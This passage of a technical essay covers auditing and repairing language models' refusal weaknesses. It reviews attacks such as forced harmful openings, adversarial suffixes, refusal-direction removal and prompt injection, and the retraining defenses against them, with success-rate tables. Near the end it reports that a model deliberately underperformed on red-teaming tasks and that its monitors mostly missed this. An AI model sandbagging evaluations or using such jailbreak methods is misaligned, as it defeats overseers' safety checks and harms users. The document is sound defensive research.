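Retraining on the wrong diagnosis works no better than the control. It lowers the success rate of attacks that exploit the named cue from 60% to 36%, and the control lowers it to 35%. With the right diagnosis, the retrained model does 27 points better than the control on attacks that exploit the named cue and 8 points worse on unrelated attacks. The difference between these two results, 35 points, measures how specific the repair is. For the wrong diagnosis, it is −2 points. A repair that only made the model refuse more would also score near zero.

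A repair can fail even when the diagnosis is right, for instance because the training was too short. The auditor should therefore repeat the controlled edits on the repaired model. If alarming words still affect its refusals, the training didn't remove the dependence, and the test of the diagnosis is inconclusive. If the words no longer affect refusals but the attacks still work, the diagnosis was wrong or incomplete.

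A repair can also succeed when the diagnosis is wrong. Suppose refusal depends on alarming words, but the auditor thinks it depends on short length and trains the model to refuse long harmful requests. If those requests are also plainly worded, the training will fix the dependence on alarming words. To prevent this, the repair data should vary the other suspected properties, so that about half of the long requests contain alarming words.

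No known study has run this test on a cue that a trained attacker revealed. Published repairs are based on other evidence, and few have a suitable control.

### Refusing after a harmful opening

Qi and colleagues followed up their diagnosis, that refusal depends on the first few tokens of the answer, with a repair. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples, each with a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. The training raised

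log p(r | x, first k tokens of h)

where k was 0 half of the time and otherwise a random number from 1 to 100. The model therefore practised breaking off a harmful answer and refusing. Harmless requests had 80% of the weight in the loss. Their target answers came from the original model, so that its behavior on them would stay the same.

| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Forcing the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
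| Forcing the first 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adversarial suffix, same set of requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Adversarial suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varying the sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The success rate of forced openings, the attack closest to the diagnosis, fell by more than 90%, while that of suffixes fell by half on the same requests. Programs that search for suffixes usually optimize for making an agreeable opening likely, so the diagnosis implies some drop for suffixes too. The suffixes that still worked may also have acted in another way, such as by weakening the refusal signal, as one suffix did in Qwen 1.8B.

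The comparison is with the original model, so some of the improvement could come from extra refusal training of any kind. Training on the same 256 requests with k always set to 0 would be a simple control. The forced openings in the test were also no longer than those in training, so the results don't show whether the model would recover after 500 harmful tokens.

The model lost little general ability in retraining. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. But AlpacaEval consists of ordinary instructions, so it is unlikely to detect a new tendency to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. Fine-tuning on harmful examples could still undo the model's refusals, although it succeeded less often in several cases.

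### Training without the refusal signal

In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) start from the diagnosis that attacks work by weakening the refusal direction. They ran four kinds of attack on three models and found that successful prompts shifted the activations roughly opposite to this direction. Resetting the activation along this direction to its usual level for harmful requests stopped almost all the attacks. This supports the diagnosis less than it seems to, because adding the refusal direction can cause refusals no matter how the attacks worked.

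Their repair, ReFAT, is a better test. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless requests, plus 150 harmless ones from XSTest that sound dangerous. On some of the harmful requests, they removed the refusal direction from the activations during training, so the model had to learn to refuse without it. They recomputed the direction every four steps because training changes it. They also trained a copy of each model on the same data without removing anything, which is close to the control that an audit needs. These are the success rates for Mistral-7B, averaged over three judges:

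| Attack | Original | Same data, nothing removed | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain harmful requests) | 41.1% | 13.5% | 5.8% |
| Jailbreak templates written by people | 72.9% | 15.3% | 6.5% |
| Adversarial suffix | 63.5% | 57.5% | 16.6% |
| Prompts that a language model revises after each failure | 69.7% | 43.4% | 21.8% |
| Removing the refusal direction | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |

The control shows that ordinary refusal training accounts for 58 of the 66 points of ReFAT's improvement against jailbreak templates. Against suffixes, it accounts for only 6 of 47 points, so removing the direction produced most of that improvement.

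Even so, the drop in successful suffix attacks doesn't show that suffixes work through the refusal direction. Yu and colleagues tested another method that ignores this direction. It changes the numerical representation of the input words in whatever way most encourages a harmful answer, and trains the model to refuse anyway. Suffix attacks against models trained this way succeeded 19.9% of the time on Mistral-7B and 11.8% on Llama-3-8B, close to ReFAT's 16.6% and 13.3%. Training under any strong disturbance may therefore be enough to make a model resist suffixes. ReFAT did much better against revised prompts on Mistral-7B, where 45.7% of attacks succeeded against the other method.

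ReFAT also adds little compute. It needs about 50% more forward passes than ordinary fine-tuning and no extra backward passes, while the other method needs eleven times as many of both. Mistral-7B answered 88.4% of harmless XSTest requests after either ReFAT or ordinary refusal training, down from 92.4% before, so removing the direction didn't add to over-refusal on this test. But the training data included other XSTest requests, so the model may refuse less familiar harmless requests more often.

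Some suffixes still worked on the repaired Llama-3-8B, and several led it to answer in Italian or slang. Yu and colleagues had computed the refusal direction from ordinary English requests, and they suggest using more varied requests. An auditor would next suspect unusual language as a cue.

### A repair that left one direction in control

Latent adversarial training also disturbs a model's activations during training, but it doesn't target the refusal direction. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, expected it to spread refusal over more directions. They compared the original Llama-2-7B-Chat with two versions, one trained while its fourth-layer activations were disturbed and the other while its input representation was disturbed.

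The fourth-layer training had the opposite effect. For pairs of harmful and harmless requests, two directions explained about 74% of the variation in activation differences, compared with 54% in the original model and 49% in the version trained with input disturbances. Abbas and colleagues then computed a refusal direction from each model's own activations and removed it. The model with fourth-layer training still refused 16.9% of 520 harmful requests, compared with 20.4% for the original and 38.1% for the version with input disturbances. The 3.5-point gap between the first two could be chance, but either way it is not evidence that the fourth-layer training made refusal less dependent on one direction.

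The retrained model resisted somewhat more when they removed the original model's refusal direction instead. An auditor who measured the direction once and reused it after the repair would therefore overestimate the improvement. Yu and colleagues tested a released Llama-3-8B model that had undergone a later form of this training and found a similar difference between attacks. The success rate of suffix attacks fell from 27.1% to 9.1%, while the success rate of removing the refusal direction fell only from 53.3% to 45.0%.

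### Making successful jailbreaks resemble failed ones

In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) propose that jailbreaks succeed because they are unfamiliar to the model and activate features that have little to do with the request. They tested nearly 10,000 prompts from the public WildJailbreak collection on Llama-3.1-8B. They applied a sparse autoencoder to the activations at each prompt's last token and picked the 100 features most correlated with jailbreak success. On average, 10.2 of these were active in successful jailbreaks and 5.3 in failed ones. Because they picked the features for this correlation, the gap alone is weak evidence that the features caused the jailbreaks to succeed.

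To repair the model, Suresh and colleagues trained a small set of added weights to make the features of successful jailbreaks match the average for failed ones. On 1,988 held-out prompts from the same collection, the share that drew a harmful answer fell from 46% to 7%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.09%. The repaired model refused 3.0% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, compared with 3.5% for the original. The baseline, a separate classifier that screens prompts, flagged 48.3% of the jailbreaks.

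Although the repair worked impressively well, these figures are little evidence about whether the diagnosis is right. By the last token of the prompt, a model's activations may already reflect whether it will refuse. Training the model so that its activations on successful jailbreaks match those on failed ones would then teach it to refuse the successful ones, whether or not unfamiliar features had made them work. A useful control would match the activations only along the refusal direction. If that worked equally well, the unfamiliar features would not be needed to explain the result.

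Retraining may also have created some new failures. It stopped 90.4% of the jailbreaks that had worked, and those that still worked make up about 4.4% of all test prompts. The other 2.6 points or so of the retrained model's failure rate would then have to come from prompts the original model had refused. Some of this could be chance, since a model's answers can vary from run to run.

### Training on attacks without a diagnosis

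Developers can also train a model on an attacker's prompts without working out why the prompts succeed. Lee and colleagues took 1,024 prompts from each of their six attackers, generated refusals to them, and fine-tuned a separate copy of Gemma-2b-it on each set. Then they tested every copy against every attacker. The copy trained on prompts from the retrained GFlowNet attacker resisted the other reinforcement-learning attackers best, and none of the other copies could resist that attacker's prompts. Scores on six general benchmarks hardly changed, but the benchmarks don't measure over-refusal.

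All the copies were trained on the same number of prompts, which makes this a partial control. But the REINFORCE attacker's prompts were nearly identical, so its copy was trained to refuse essentially one prompt a thousand times. The result supports training on varied attacks, but it doesn't show which property of the prompts the model learned to resist. An auditor could test this by retraining one copy on prompts that exploit the suspected cue and another on an equally varied random selection from the same pool.

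At OpenAI, Wallace and colleagues included attacks from GPT-Red in GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning. The published results are about prompt injection, so they are only indirect evidence about refusal, which requires recognising that the user's own request is harmful.

To make the tests differ from the training data, Wallace and colleagues ranked attacks by how often they worked, trained the model on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out every agentic coding task and one dataset from each domain, such as web search. After training, GPT-5.6 resisted from just over 50% to 89% of the attacks, depending on the held-out set. In a separate held-out exercise, GPT-Red could test and revise its attacks on GPT-5.6, and fewer than 4% succeeded.

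According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI also reports 99.95% robustness to GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, where the attack is in the user's message. The held-out sets contain indirect injections, which arrive through tools and files, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, a model can be more than 99% robust to familiar kinds of attack and much less robust to others.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%, but these models differ in far more than this training. The Hacker News (2026) reports a more recent comparison, in which GPT-5.6 Sol failed one sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on a benchmark of direct injections. GPT-5.5 had also trained on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red.

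A smaller experiment is more informative because it varied only the attacker. Models trained against an attacker that was also learning became more robust than models trained against fixed attackers, and they improved faster. This supports using trained attackers for repair, but again doesn't identify a cue.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol without refusing more harmless ones. This is encouraging for safety training overall, but comparing two released models can't isolate the effect of one repair.

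### What a lower success rate can hide

A model trained on an attacker's prompts may learn only to recognise the attacker's style. Wallace and colleagues warn that models can quickly overfit to the attack patterns in their training data and remain vulnerable to attackers that adapt. To check for this, the auditor can ask other people or models to exploit the same cue in their own words. The auditor can also write harmless requests in the attacker's style. For example, if the attacker phrased everything as an engineering specification, the repaired model should still help to specify a garden pump.

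The model may also have become more cautious in general. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) saw this in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, where they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to reason about safety. Their early runs used only harmful prompts and rewarded safe answers. The reward soon reached its maximum, the responses became short, and the model refused even harmless and ambiguous requests, because a bare refusal earned the full reward. They solved this by mixing in harmless and ambiguous requests and rewarding helpful answers to them. A repair needs the same mixture, and the harmless requests in the test should come from a different source than those in training.

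The repair may also replace the old cue with a new one. If the added harmful requests are all set in a workplace, for example, the model may learn to refuse when a request mentions a workplace. It would then resist attacks like those in the repair data but would still answer the same harmful request in another setting.

### Training a new attacker against the repaired model

Old prompts can't reveal a new cue, because the attacker wrote them to exploit a different model. Any static jailbreak evaluation has this limitation, including those in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*. When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker and a defender together, the attacker's success fell each time the defender learned to resist a strategy, then recovered as the attacker found another.

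The auditor should therefore train one new attacker against the repaired model and another against the control, using the same starting weights, judge and settings as before. This table uses invented numbers to show what the auditor might find in four cases. In all four, the old attacker's saved prompts now succeed only 5% of the time.

| | Cue removed | Model learned the attacker's style | Model refuses more of everything | New cue |
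|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same cue in other people's words | 6% | 45% | 5% | 6% |
| Harmless requests refused | 5% | 7% | 40% | 6% |
| New attacker's success | 25% | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| New attacker's usual prompt | a kind that also works on the original model | the old cue in new phrasing | no clear favorite | a kind that fails on the original model |

The new attacker may well find a different kind of prompt even if the repair worked, because the old cue could have hidden another weakness. As with the later rounds of *Active Attacks*, replaying the new prompts on the original model shows whether it already had that weakness.

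The attack distribution can change in misleading ways. Take the earlier attacker that started with 60% direct requests, 30% role-play and 10% technical wording, with success rates of 10%, 20% and 60%. Suppose the repair lowers the success rate of technical wording to 10% and changes nothing else. With β = 0.2, the ideal attacker's distribution becomes:

| Style | Share against the original | Share against the repaired model |
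|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 26% | 50% |
| Role-play | 21% | 41% |
| Technical wording | 53% | 8% |

The share of role-play prompts nearly doubles, although role-play works no better than before. The shares have to add up to 100%, so when technical wording stops working, the shares of the other styles rise. An auditor who looked only at the shares might report a new weakness to role-play. Comparing ratios avoids this mistake. There are about 0.82 role-play prompts for each direct request both before and after the repair, so the relative success of these two styles hasn't changed. The ratio of technical prompts to direct requests falls from 2.03 to 0.167. Multiplying the logarithm of 0.167/2.03 by β gives −0.5, which matches the 50-point drop in the success of technical prompts.

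As in the original audit, the auditor should also measure success rates directly and use several random seeds. If only one new attacker in five succeeds, a single run would probably make the repair look complete.

An attacker that is weak or doesn't try can make a failed repair look successful. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the model underperformed on safety research tasks, including red-teaming, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The auditor can check for this by training the same attacker against the original model again. If the attacker no longer finds the old weakness there, its failure on the repaired model is no evidence that the repair worked.
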